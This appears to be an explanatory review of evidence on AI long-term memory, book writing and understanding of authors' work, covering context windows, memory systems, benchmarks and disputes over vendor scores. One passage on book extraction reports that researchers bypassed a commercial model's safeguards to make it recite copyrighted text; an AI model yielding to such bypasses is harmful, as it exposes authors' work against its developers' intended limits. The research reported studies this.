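# Long-term memory, book-length writing and new ideas in AI systems: the evidence and the forecasts

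## The abilities in question and the kinds of evidence for them

Language models are computer programs that produce text. People use them to answer questions, write prose and code, and do parts of scientific research. Forecasters have predicted that AI systems built on these models will remember an author's whole body of work, write publishable books, keep up with current research and produce ideas that nobody has had before.

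An author who has published ten books of 100,000 words each, a million words in all, might hear that an AI will soon know everything she has written, write the eleventh book, follow the literature in her field and add new ideas. These are four predictions, though she may take them as one, and any of them could come true while the others fail.

### Four abilities

Knowing the ten books means being able to use anything in them when it matters, such as the fact that a character lost a brother in the second book, or that the author gave up an argument in the seventh that she had made in the third. An ordinary search program can do a little of this but cannot write a page. Writing the eleventh book means producing a coherent text of about 100,000 words that a publisher or a reader would want. A good ghostwriter might manage that after reading two of the ten books, but with a dozen details wrong.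 Following the literature means keeping up with recent work by other people, which a research assistant can do well for years without writing anything long. A new idea is one that nobody has had before. People usually also mean one that turns out to be worth having, and many well-read scholars never have an idea of this kind.

The abilities partly depend on each other. Judging whether an idea is new requires checking what others have published, so a system that follows the literature badly will tend to present old ideas as new ones. Writing the eleventh book of a series requires remembering the first ten. But checking the literature and remembering earlier books are not enough to produce a new idea or write the next book.

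Skill at a hard task is decent evidence that a person can do related easier tasks, but much weaker evidence that an AI system can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls current systems' capabilities "jagged" because a system can do very well on difficult tests and still fail at some basic tasks.

A language model can "know" something in several senses, because its information can be stored in different places. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI systems that take actions, distinguishes the text of the current conversation, the memory of past episodes and a learned skill, and warns against treating them as interchangeable.

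### How a language model holds and uses information

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network processes a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. The trained model then produces text one piece at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so the model itself does not store anything from a conversation.

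Those pieces of text are called tokens, and each may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about three quarters of an English word, which makes the ten books about 1.3 million tokens. Companies divide text differently, so the count varies. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, or between 1.25 and 1.7 million tokens for the ten books. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, which makes the books about 1.8 million tokens.

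The count matters because of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data, and the model's own answer also takes up room in it. The leading models of November 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family) all have windows of about a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). By Anthropic's figures, only about five and a half of the ten books would fit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that earlier model accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, or not quite seven books. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so a model may use a text poorly even if it fits.

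There are other ways to get the books into the system. If they were in the training data, the weights may already hold some of their content. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text, which is a reason not to expect a complete record. The author could also pay for fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on chosen texts. Only experiments can show whether that gives the model her style, the facts in her books, or both.

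In retrieval, software searches stored copies of the books and places the relevant passages in the context window, without changing the model's weights. This works better for a question answered in one paragraph than for a question about how the author's treatment of guilt changed over thirty years, which no single passage answers. A memory system also writes, stores and updates notes for a model, and retrieves them across separate sessions. Researchers test such systems by asking about things that came up several sessions earlier.

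A different limit, the knowledge cut-off, affects a model's ability to follow the literature. Nothing published after this date was in the model's training data. TecAdmin lists cut-offs of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A paper from October 2026 is therefore available to either model only through the context window, when a user pastes it in or the system looks it up.

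A language model can look things up when it is run as an agent, which means in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or changing a file. Software carries out the action and puts the result into the context window, and the model chooses again until the task is done. The prompts, tools and control software around the model make up the harness. Writing a long book usually requires an agent, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra produce at most 128,000 tokens in one response, slightly under 100,000 words even by OpenAI's more generous conversion rule. Google, however, offers an option that raises the limit for Gemini 4 to a million tokens. An agent can draft a chapter, save it, consult its notes and start the next chapter. The same model may do well in one harness and badly in another, so a result describes the model and harness together.

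### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that AI has one of these abilities may come from a controlled experiment, a benchmark, field data from markets or a single demonstration, and each supports a different kind of claim.

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people or materials to conditions that differ in one respect and compare the outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a common design in which some participants get access to AI and others do not, and the difference between the groups estimates the effect of access. To study writing, researchers can instead show readers passages without revealing which ones a person wrote. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the condition that varied, which makes experiments more direct evidence of cause than benchmarks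 or sales figures.

However, an experiment's results apply only to what it tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a medical trial, which supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested. An average benefit does not show that every diagnosis was sound. Similarly, readers' preference for a machine's 500-word passages does not show that they would prefer its novel. Results also depend on which tasks are included. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that software developers in its productivity research were selective about which tasks they put into the study. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, the experiment will understate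 the help.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Other researchers can repeat it, and it allows comparisons between models and over time. Problems arise when people treat the score as the ability itself, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that most AI research does. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out its parts, which include content validity (whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability) and predictive validity (whether the score predicts later performance). For example, a test of finding one odd sentence hidden in a million tokens has poor content validity as a test of knowing ten books, because the author will seldom want to know about one odd sentence.

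Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* why benchmark scores can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. Scores are too high when developers train for the test, since a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, or when test questions leak into training data. They are too low when an agent that could do the job gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, or when evaluators with hundreds of tasks to run can spend only a little on each. No simple check can establish that a chapter of prose is good, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another. Those scores are informative only to the extent that the judge agrees with human readers.

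Field data from markets (sales, publishing contracts, prizes) record what people did when they had something at stake. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that long-running field studies can show who uses AI, in which situations and with what consequences, while abstract scores leave organisations to guess. But a book's sales also depend on factors such as its price, its cover and the name on it, and buyers may not know how it was produced. Researchers who want to count machine-written books often have to rely on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text a language model wrote, so the count includes the detectors' errors. The number of failures is also often missing, which makes it impossible to tell whether ten successful titles came from twenty attempts or 200,000.

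Gatekeepers also let flawed work through. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing. The researchers conclude that a platform's acceptance is a rough signal of quality.

A single demonstration is one finished piece of work, such as a novel or a proof. If genuine, it is enough to refute the claim that no AI could ever produce such work, but it does not establish how often the system would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues defend demonstrations in which evaluators give an agent a long, realistic task and study the record of what it did. They argue that these give early warning, because what works once under favourable conditions may soon become common. They concede that such demonstrations cannot cleanly rank models, because the difference between two agents may be smaller than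 the variation between runs of the same agent.

Different claims about AI-written books need different kinds of evidence. One good case is enough to support "an AI will write a publishable book", but "AI will write publishable books routinely" requires a success rate. "Readers will like them as much as human-written books" requires an experiment, and "people will buy them" requires sales figures. A forecast that doesn't specify which of these it means will be hard to settle.

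### Human help, success rate and selection

How to interpret any kind of evidence depends mostly on how much a human helped, how often the system succeeds, and who selected the example.

Human help is easiest to count when it comes as separate interventions. In the iPhone exercise, Kapoor and colleagues logged five. They attributed four to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which could not find login credentials it already had. They recommend recording when, why and how people intervene. In writing and research, the help is more spread out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, divides it into five questions: who picks the problem, who judges whether the result is new and valid, whether the system acts without approval at each step, whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results, and whether the researchers disclose their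 interventions. The same questions apply to the eleventh book, whose author may have chosen the subject and thrown out the weak chapters without writing a sentence.

A system's autonomy is distinct from the value of its work, since a system can work entirely alone and produce nothing useful. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems on six levels of human intervention and asks researchers to report the level separately from the system's capability, its reliability and the importance of its discoveries.

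Work done by both people and AI also doesn't fit a single label. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted research in information theory, gives two cases that neither "human-proved" nor "AI-proved" describes. A mathematician may develop most of a proof and use AI for one decisive step, or a largely machine-made argument may depend on a crucial human correction. The paper also separates a step's origin from its verification, so a step that came from an AI remains an AI contribution after people have verified it. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with an AI system named Co-Scientist, gives a good example of how to disclose contributions. A table in its appendix states what the system proposed and what the mathematician supplied or repaired for each component of the paper.

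A reported success rate can depend on how many attempts the system was allowed. Suppose a system has a probability p = 0.05 of writing a publishable story on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. That is 5% for one attempt, 64% for twenty and 95% for sixty. A report could truthfully give any of these figures for the same system, so a reader who does not know k cannot tell whether a high figure means that the system usually succeeds or that it was given many attempts.

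A low success rate matters more when the successes are harder to find. If a computer can check the proofs, one success in sixty attempts may be well worth having. But a person reading 250 words a minute would need 400 hours to read sixty novels of 100,000 words each.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes the "best-of-n" method, in which a model generates several solutions, grades them and submits the strongest. The article compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best answer. Selection is part of a system's ability when the system does it, though it requires more computation, but an example chosen by the developers is weak evidence of the system's typical output. The mathematician Terence Tao raised a related concern about AI results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest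 for school students. The newsletter The Sizzle quotes him advising caution about comparisons when the test method was "self-selected by the competing teams".

Critics also choose their examples, and a screenshot of an absurd mistake is as unrepresentative as a company's best demonstration. Choosing is also a form of human help. An editor who reads forty machine drafts of a chapter and keeps one has contributed her judgement of what is good, even if she changes no words, but a count of human edits would miss that contribution.

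## Keeping information from one session to the next

Long-term memory in an AI system means storing information in one session, updating it when later sessions change it, and using it when it is relevant. Suppose the author of the ten books tells an assistant in March that she has renamed a character, tells it in May that she has changed the name again, and asks it for a synopsis in June. An assistant with long-term memory uses the May name without a reminder.

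A long context window does not by itself keep information between sessions, because its contents disappear when the session ends (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, *From Recall to Forgetting*, 2026). Mem0, which sells memory software, describes long context as solving the problem of capacity and memory as solving the problem of continuity (*LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard*, 2026).

A model keeps what it learned in training from one session to the next, but that knowledge stops at the cut-off date and leaves out most private information. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on how certain customised websites behaved, without giving them any record of earlier work on those sites. The best model answered 14.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers had picked questions that such models tended to get wrong, because they wanted to test memory rather than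 general knowledge.

### Four ways to carry information over

The simplest method is to save every past conversation and put all of it into the context window each time. No details are lost in summarizing, and the model can compare any two passages. But the model has to process the whole history again for every question. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, measured about 96,000 tokens and 8.7 seconds per question with this method, against 1,800 tokens and 1.1 seconds when software first picked out the ten most relevant messages. The full-history method was also less accurate, at 22% against 78%, probably in part because they used a small open model, Qwen3-30B, and cut the oldest text from histories longer than 100,000 tokens.

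The ten books alone are too long for a million-token window. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) describes a simple policy of dropping the oldest text first when the window is full. In her case, that would remove the early books.

Retrieval from an index avoids this. Software cuts the stored text into passages, and a small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and retrieves the closest passages. (Some systems match words instead, or do both.) Storing text this way needs no language model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a search took about a hundredth of a second, and replacing one embedding model with a stronger one raised accuracy on the same questions from 63% to 78%.

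Hu and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs with retrieved passages than with the text itself when a task depends on a whole book. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise novels. It scored 28.9 out of 100 when it was given as much of each novel as fit in its context window, and at most 19.0 when it was given passages selected by ordinary search.

A memory system can also have a language model write notes. After each exchange, the model picks out facts that seem worth keeping and compares them with similar facts already stored. It then adds, replaces or deletes notes. This takes far more computation than indexing. Zhou and colleagues tested six memory systems. To process one conversation of about 115,000 tokens, the fastest, LightMem, took six minutes, and the slowest, A-Mem, took over three and a half hours. At A-Mem's rate, the ten books would take about two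 days.

Notes can go wrong when the model writes them or when the software searches for them. In August 2024, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as a chat went on, while Coze, another commercial assistant, often failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly. Zhou and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by skipping the search and giving the answering model exactly the notes that came from the relevant messages. With notes from four of the six systems, the model still did substantially worse than with the original messages, so those systems had lost information when writing the notes. The other two, A-Mem and MemoryBank, had kept nearly everything but scored 21 to 22 percentage points lower when they had to search for it.

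Some systems discard notes on purpose. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), MemoryBank imitates human forgetting by reinforcing important, often-used notes and letting neglected ones fade. This is sensible for a user's lunch preferences but risky for a novelist, who may mention a character's lost brother once in book two and need him again in book eleven.

The remaining method is continual learning, which stores new experience in the model's weights by training it further during use. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, suggest that a long-term memory might be a small add-on set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, that training keeps adjusting. Such a model would not need to search for what it had learned. But every update requires training, and each user would need separate weights. Training on new material can also damage what a model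 learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nor can anyone correct a single fact in the weights as they would in a note. If the author renames a character, a notes file needs a one-line edit, while the weights need more training. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that memory held in weights remained largely within academic research and was typically less capable than the commercial systems that store text.

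### What the benchmarks test

Researchers have built several benchmarks for long-term memory. They differ most in the amount of history and in how often the facts change.

| Benchmark | History | Questions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (2024) | 10 conversations of roughly 9,000 to 16,000 tokens | 1,540 scored | Details spread over many sessions |
| LongMemEval (2024) | About 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens per question | 500 | Facts mentioned in passing, some later updated |
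| MemoryAgentBench (2025) | 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens | 2,071 | Learning from examples, understanding novels, replacing old facts |
| BEAM (2025) | 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 | Ten abilities, including handling contradictions |
| Memora (2026) | Simulated conversations over a week, a month or a quarter | 600 | Frequent revisions and deletions |
| LongMemEval-V2 (2026) | About 25 million or 115 million tokens | 451 | Experience of working on particular websites |

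LongMemEval tests five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about dates, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history does not contain the answer. Its designers hid the facts in ordinary requests. For example, a simulated user reveals that he has bought a car by asking for help with car insurance. At the launch in 2024, GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions when it received only the relevant sessions and 61% when it received the whole 115,000-token history, a relative drop of 30%. The smaller open models had larger relative drops. Wu, Wang and colleagues also had people type much shorter histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and ask 97 of the questions in a new session. ChatGPT with GPT-4o got 58% right, compared with 92% when the same model could read the conversations directly.

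MemoryAgentBench, by Hu and colleagues, feeds a system text in pieces and then tests four competencies: accurate retrieval, learning a new task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting (replacing outdated facts). In the forgetting test, the system gets a long numbered list of facts containing pairs that contradict each other, and is told that the higher-numbered fact is the newer one. Some questions need one fact, such as the country where a tool originated, and others need a chain of facts, such as where a certain person's spouse died. The best system, GPT-5-mini with the whole list in its context window, got 78% of the single-fact questions right but only 28% of the chain questions. The difficulty came mostly from the length of the list. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 80% of the chain questions correctly with a list of 6,000 tokens and 14% with one of 32,000.

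BEAM, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), extends the histories to 10 million tokens. The researchers generated each conversation from a planned storyline about one simulated user, because earlier benchmarks often joined unrelated chats whose topics were easy to tell apart. Given as much of the conversation as would fit in its context window, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.26 out of 1 at a million tokens and 0.10 at 10 million. A system that combined retrieval, the most recent messages and running notes raised the score at 10 million tokens to 0.27.

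On BEAM's questions about contradictory statements, no model scored above 0.06 at any length with any method. These low scores may be due as much to the grading as to the models. When Zhou and colleagues ran the shortest version with a newer model and a corrected grading prompt, the best systems scored about 55% on the same type of question. Mem0 reports that its own system scored 64.1% overall on BEAM at a million tokens and 48.6% at 10 million, well below its results on the older benchmarks.

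Uddin and colleagues designed Memora around change, on the grounds that earlier tests rarely revised a fact more than once or twice. Over a simulated quarter, each of ten users has about 2,000 sessions and makes some 430 updates or deletions. The scoring penalises answers that use outdated facts:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

Here P is the share of required current facts that the answer contains, A is the share of outdated facts it leaves out, and λ is the share of grading criteria that concern outdated facts. If a question has one current fact and one outdated fact, and the answer presents both as true, then P = 1, A = 0 and λ = 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The same answer would get full marks on a test that checked only for the current fact.

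The best memory system scored 72 out of 100 after a week and 41 after three months on questions that required recalling stored information. GPT-5.2, given as much of the conversation as would fit, scored about 23 after three months. Questions that required calculating or combining facts were much harder, and no system scored above 11 on them after three months. The memory systems lost more points for outdated facts as time passed, because they had accumulated more notes that they should have revised or discarded. The researchers examined 25 bad recommendations and traced 16 to outdated preferences. In one case, a user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system recommended a historical biography.

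LongMemEval-V2 has the longest histories of the six. They record, with screenshots, software agents working on shopping, forum and office-administration websites. In the larger set, each question comes with about 115 million tokens of history, or 60 to 90 times the length of the ten books. The memory system must find the relevant evidence and pass up to 200,000 tokens of it to a fixed model, which answers the question. The strongest ordinary retrieval method averaged 48.5%. Wu, Ji and colleagues got 72.5% by storing the original records as files and having a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4-mini, search them using an overview and written instructions. This system's score fell by only about five points when the histories grew from 25 million to 115 million tokens. However, it took around two minutes per question and correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about recurring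 pitfalls.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the absolute scores probably understate what the best systems of December 2026 can do. The comparisons between methods may apply better to those systems, but they can also change with the model. Zhou and colleagues found that notes helped the smallest models most, and that plain retrieval did better than notes when the answering model was larger and could take in more of the original text.

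### Why vendors and independent testers disagree

Vendors now report scores above 90% on the older tests. Mem0 reports 94.4% for its own system on LongMemEval. ContextStream (2026), another vendor, reported 96.8% in October 2026, or 484 of the 500 questions. Zhou and colleagues, who have no product in this comparison, got 64% from the best of the six memory systems they tested and 57% from an older version of Mem0. Plain retrieval from the original messages scored 78%, higher than all six.

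Much of this disagreement comes from testing different things under the same name. Mem0 rewrote its software in April 2026, and its own figure for the previous version was 67.8%. The answering model also matters, and Zhou and colleagues used a small one. *Eywa* (2026), which presents another memory system, points out that a stronger note-writing model, a stronger answering model or a more lenient LLM judge can each raise the final score. The questions have changed too. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) says that results from a cleaned September 2025 version of LongMemEval are not comparable with the original paper's. The same study found that two judges agreed on 97% of answers, yet swapping one for the other changed one of its comparisons from a gain to a tie.

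The numbers sometimes measure different outcomes. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, a critique by a competitor, points out that the memory product MemPalace reported how often the right passage appeared among the top five search results. Other systems report how often the final answer was correct, which is a harder test.

High scores can be reproducible and still overstate a system's ability. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) confirmed LongMemEval scores of 479 and 475 out of 500 with a recount, and regrading the same answers changed only three marks. But the developers had used the same questions to build the system, so the audit concludes that the scores do not establish an advantage on new questions. ContextStream likewise refers to a "tuning half" of the test. A system tuned to do well on 250 questions about simulated users may do worse with a real author's archive.

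LoCoMo has more basic faults. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of its 1,540 reference answers, so a perfect system should score about 93.6%. Mem0's page lists rivals' claims of 94.7% and 96.1%, and ContextStream reports 95.7%. A lenient judge could produce scores above 93.6%. When penfieldlabs submitted deliberately wrong answers that were vague but on the right topic, the usual LLM judge accepted 63% of them. Zep, a competitor of Mem0, also pointed out that in Mem0's own early results, giving the model the entire conversation scored about 73%, while Mem0's system scored about 68%.

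The smaller LongMemEval set, which most vendors use, fits into most current context windows, as penfieldlabs notes, so a system can do well without storing anything between sessions. Its histories of 115,000 tokens come to about 86,000 words, which is less than one of the author's ten books. A score of 95% is good evidence that a carefully tuned system can find facts in one book's worth of chat. Results on BEAM, Memora and LongMemEval-V2 are considerably lower, and they are better evidence of how an assistant would perform after working with someone for years.

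### Whether external notes count as memory

Some researchers think all of these systems substitute for an ability that current AI lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a psychological theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each. One is long-term memory storage, which includes applying a user's corrections unprompted over time, remembering the gist of a story and recalling a text word for word after a delay. GPT-4 scored 27 points overall and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

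They reject long contexts and retrieval as answers to this, calling them "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. A full context window is expensive and, they argue, fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Retrieval finds facts in a database but cannot replace the integrated memory that learning requires. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also says that models use these methods "to fake persistence". He objects that equal weights understate the gap, because a system that could retain nothing would lose only ten points out of a hundred.

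In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that human employees are useful largely because they build up context, notice their failures and make small improvements as they go, whereas a language model begins each session with the same abilities. He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. On this view, giving a model more notes would not make up for its lack of practice.

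The reply is that a system has a memory if it reliably finds and uses what it has recorded, wherever the record is. Zhou and colleagues observe that the conversation history already persists, and that the problem is often access to it. LongMemEval-V2 provides the best evidence for this reply. In its tests, a coding agent with a folder of files answered 70% of questions about a history of 115 million tokens, with no change to its weights. The paper describes the goal as an agent that behaves like an experienced colleague.

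Both sides have a point, but about different things. The reply seems right about facts. The author does not care whether her character's name is stored in the weights or in a file, as long as the assistant gets it right. The score of zero from Hendrycks and colleagues depends on treating files and search as workarounds, and someone evaluating the model and harness together has little reason to treat them that way.

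Skills are harder to write down. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, systems saw many labelled examples of requests and then had to sort new ones into the same categories. GPT-4o-mini got 82% right with the examples in its context window, 75% with examples found by keyword search, and 32% with notes that Mem0's 2025 software had extracted from the examples. The notes evidently lost much of what made the examples useful. But notes can preserve some practical knowledge. Wu, Ji and colleagues built a retrieval system that kept written advice about procedures, and when they removed the advice, its score on questions about how to carry out tasks fell by five to eight points. Patel's saxophone comparison is therefore too pessimistic about office procedures, though it may be fair for things like an author's ear for dialogue. These tests also do not show that updating a model's weights would work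 better.

### An author who changed her mind

Suppose the author argued in book three that prison deters crime, and in book eight that it mostly does not. A reader who wants to know what she thinks now needs book eight. A reader who wants to know what she thought when she wrote book five needs book three and the order of publication. A biographer who wants to know why she changed her mind needs both books and perhaps those in between.

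A system that overwrites old notes can answer only the first of these. One that keeps everything could answer all three, but it may present the old view as the current one. Mem0 now keeps everything and acknowledges that an old fact may come up beside a newer one, but it reports 93.6% on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts. Zhou and colleagues got 89% on such questions with plain retrieval and 79% with the best memory system. Uddin and colleagues note that these questions involve updates across at most two sessions, whereas a person's opinion can shift gradually over five books.

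Retrieval can return an outdated view. A passage saying that prison deters crime and one saying that it does not are about the same subject, so their embeddings are likely to be similar, and the similarity does not show which view is current. If books three to seven all mention deterrence and only one chapter of book eight rejects it, the ten closest passages may all give the old view. Adding dates helps with this. Wu, Wang and colleagues attached dates to stored facts and used them to narrow the search, which improved retrieval of the evidence for questions about time by 7 to 11%.

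Together, the two books come to about 360,000 tokens by Anthropic's conversion. Putting both in the context window removes the search problem, but the model still has to notice that the author reversed her opinion. In Hu and colleagues' forgetting test, the facts had serial numbers and the instructions explained how to settle conflicts, but an author seldom provides either. She may never write that she was wrong, and if the books are novels, the opinion may be a character's rather than hers.

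The most promising record is probably a dated note that she defended deterrence in book three and rejected it in book eight, with her reasons and a reference to each passage. It would be enough to answer all three questions, and a person could check it. External notes suit this case well because training on all ten books would blend the two views and leave no dated entry to consult. The next section covers what such training does achieve.

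The case also shows where the critics have a good argument for integrated memory. Book five may recommend longer prison sentences because they deter crime, and book six may defend a prison-building programme on the same grounds. A human assistant who understood the change of mind about deterrence would see that she could no longer rely on either argument. Adding a note about deterrence leaves the notes about sentencing and prison building unchanged, so the model has to work out the consequences each time someone asks. The chain questions in MemoryAgentBench and the reasoning questions in Memora test something close to this, and current systems do worst on those questions.

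The author might go further and ask the assistant to forget book three. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark for such requests, counts them as fulfilled only if nobody can retrieve or infer the information through the system's memory. Deleting the file for book three would not be enough, because book eight restates book three's argument in order to reject it.

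## Working from one author's body of work

People who say that a model "knows" an author may mean any of four things. One is that it can recite her text, for example by reproducing a paragraph from the fourth of her ten books word for word. Another is that it understands her books, and can explain correctly how a character in book two lost his brother. A third is that it can write in her style, so that her readers would take a new page for hers. The fourth is that it can say what she thinks, and would answer a question about prisons as she would today. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

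### Reciting the text

A model recites a book when it reproduces the text from its weights, with no copy in the context window. Copyright lawsuits against AI companies have given researchers a reason to measure recitation precisely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have trained their models on.

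They took a stretch of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Because p is the product of 50 probabilities, it would be only about 0.5% even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated this test every ten characters through the whole book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted passage. As a check, they ran the procedure on books published after the models' training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

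Coverage varied widely between books. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, it was about 96% for the first Harry Potter book and below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Given just the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the model wrote out nearly the entire text. For most of the 200 books, coverage was under 2%. Averages hide this variation. The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection, which is compatible with its having memorized practically all of *1984*.

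Researchers only partly understand why memorization is so uneven. Repetition is one likely cause, since popular books are widely quoted and copied online. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both widely quoted online. Larger models generally memorize more. Training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had 4% and 6%. The figures also depend on prompt length. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800, so a low figure does not prove that the text is absent.

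Commercial models have safeguards against recitation, which make it harder to study what their weights contain. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of the first Harry Potter book on a plain request, and Grok 3 reproduced 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96% of it, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a model's weights contain. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

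A model has probably memorized little of the author's work unless her books are very popular. This is a small loss, because an ordinary search program can find any sentence she has published and quote it exactly.

### Understanding whole books

Models often know things about a book even when they can't recite its text, because they were also trained on summaries and reviews of it. This makes it harder to test whether a model understands a novel from reading it. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 11,584 questions about 103 well-known novels and discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, which removed most of them. After further checks for accuracy and realism, 1,124 were left.

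An earlier test, NoCha, avoided the problem by using new books, 63 of the 67 published in 2023 or 2024. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed in a single respect. The model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Human readers judged 97% of single claims correctly, which would be roughly 95% of pairs if their errors were independent.

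On average, the models got 60% of the pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to decide the answer, and 42% when the answer depended on the whole book. GPT-4-Turbo scored 100% on the standard test of finding one planted sentence in a long text, but 40% on NoCha. Models did worst on speculative fiction, where a reader has to learn the rules of an invented world. Even when the models answered correctly, their explanations were often wrong.

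Scores on newer tests are higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 79.6% of the SagaScale questions with the whole novel in its context window, 60.6% when it could search the book repeatedly, and 50.1% when software gave it only the three passages closest to the question. Its accuracy stayed about the same up to a million tokens, while the other models with windows that large became less accurate as the books got longer.

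*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested seven leading models on summarizing plots, describing the story's world and working out how much time passes in it. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, or about half of one of the author's books. Different tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. The answer to a question about the plot is usually in a few places, but working out elapsed time can depend on small remarks in every chapter.

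Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *MEMENTO*. They asked several systems 4,708 questions about roughly 160 books, using SagaScale and three other benchmarks.

| System | How it read the book | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Whole book in a window of a million tokens | 74.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | As an agent, searching the book | 69.3% |
| MEMENTO, a small model trained to take notes | As an agent, with at most 20,000 tokens at a time | 67.8% |
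| GPT-5.5 | Full-text prompt in a window of 232,000 tokens | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, the same small model before training | As an agent, searching the book | 36.9% |

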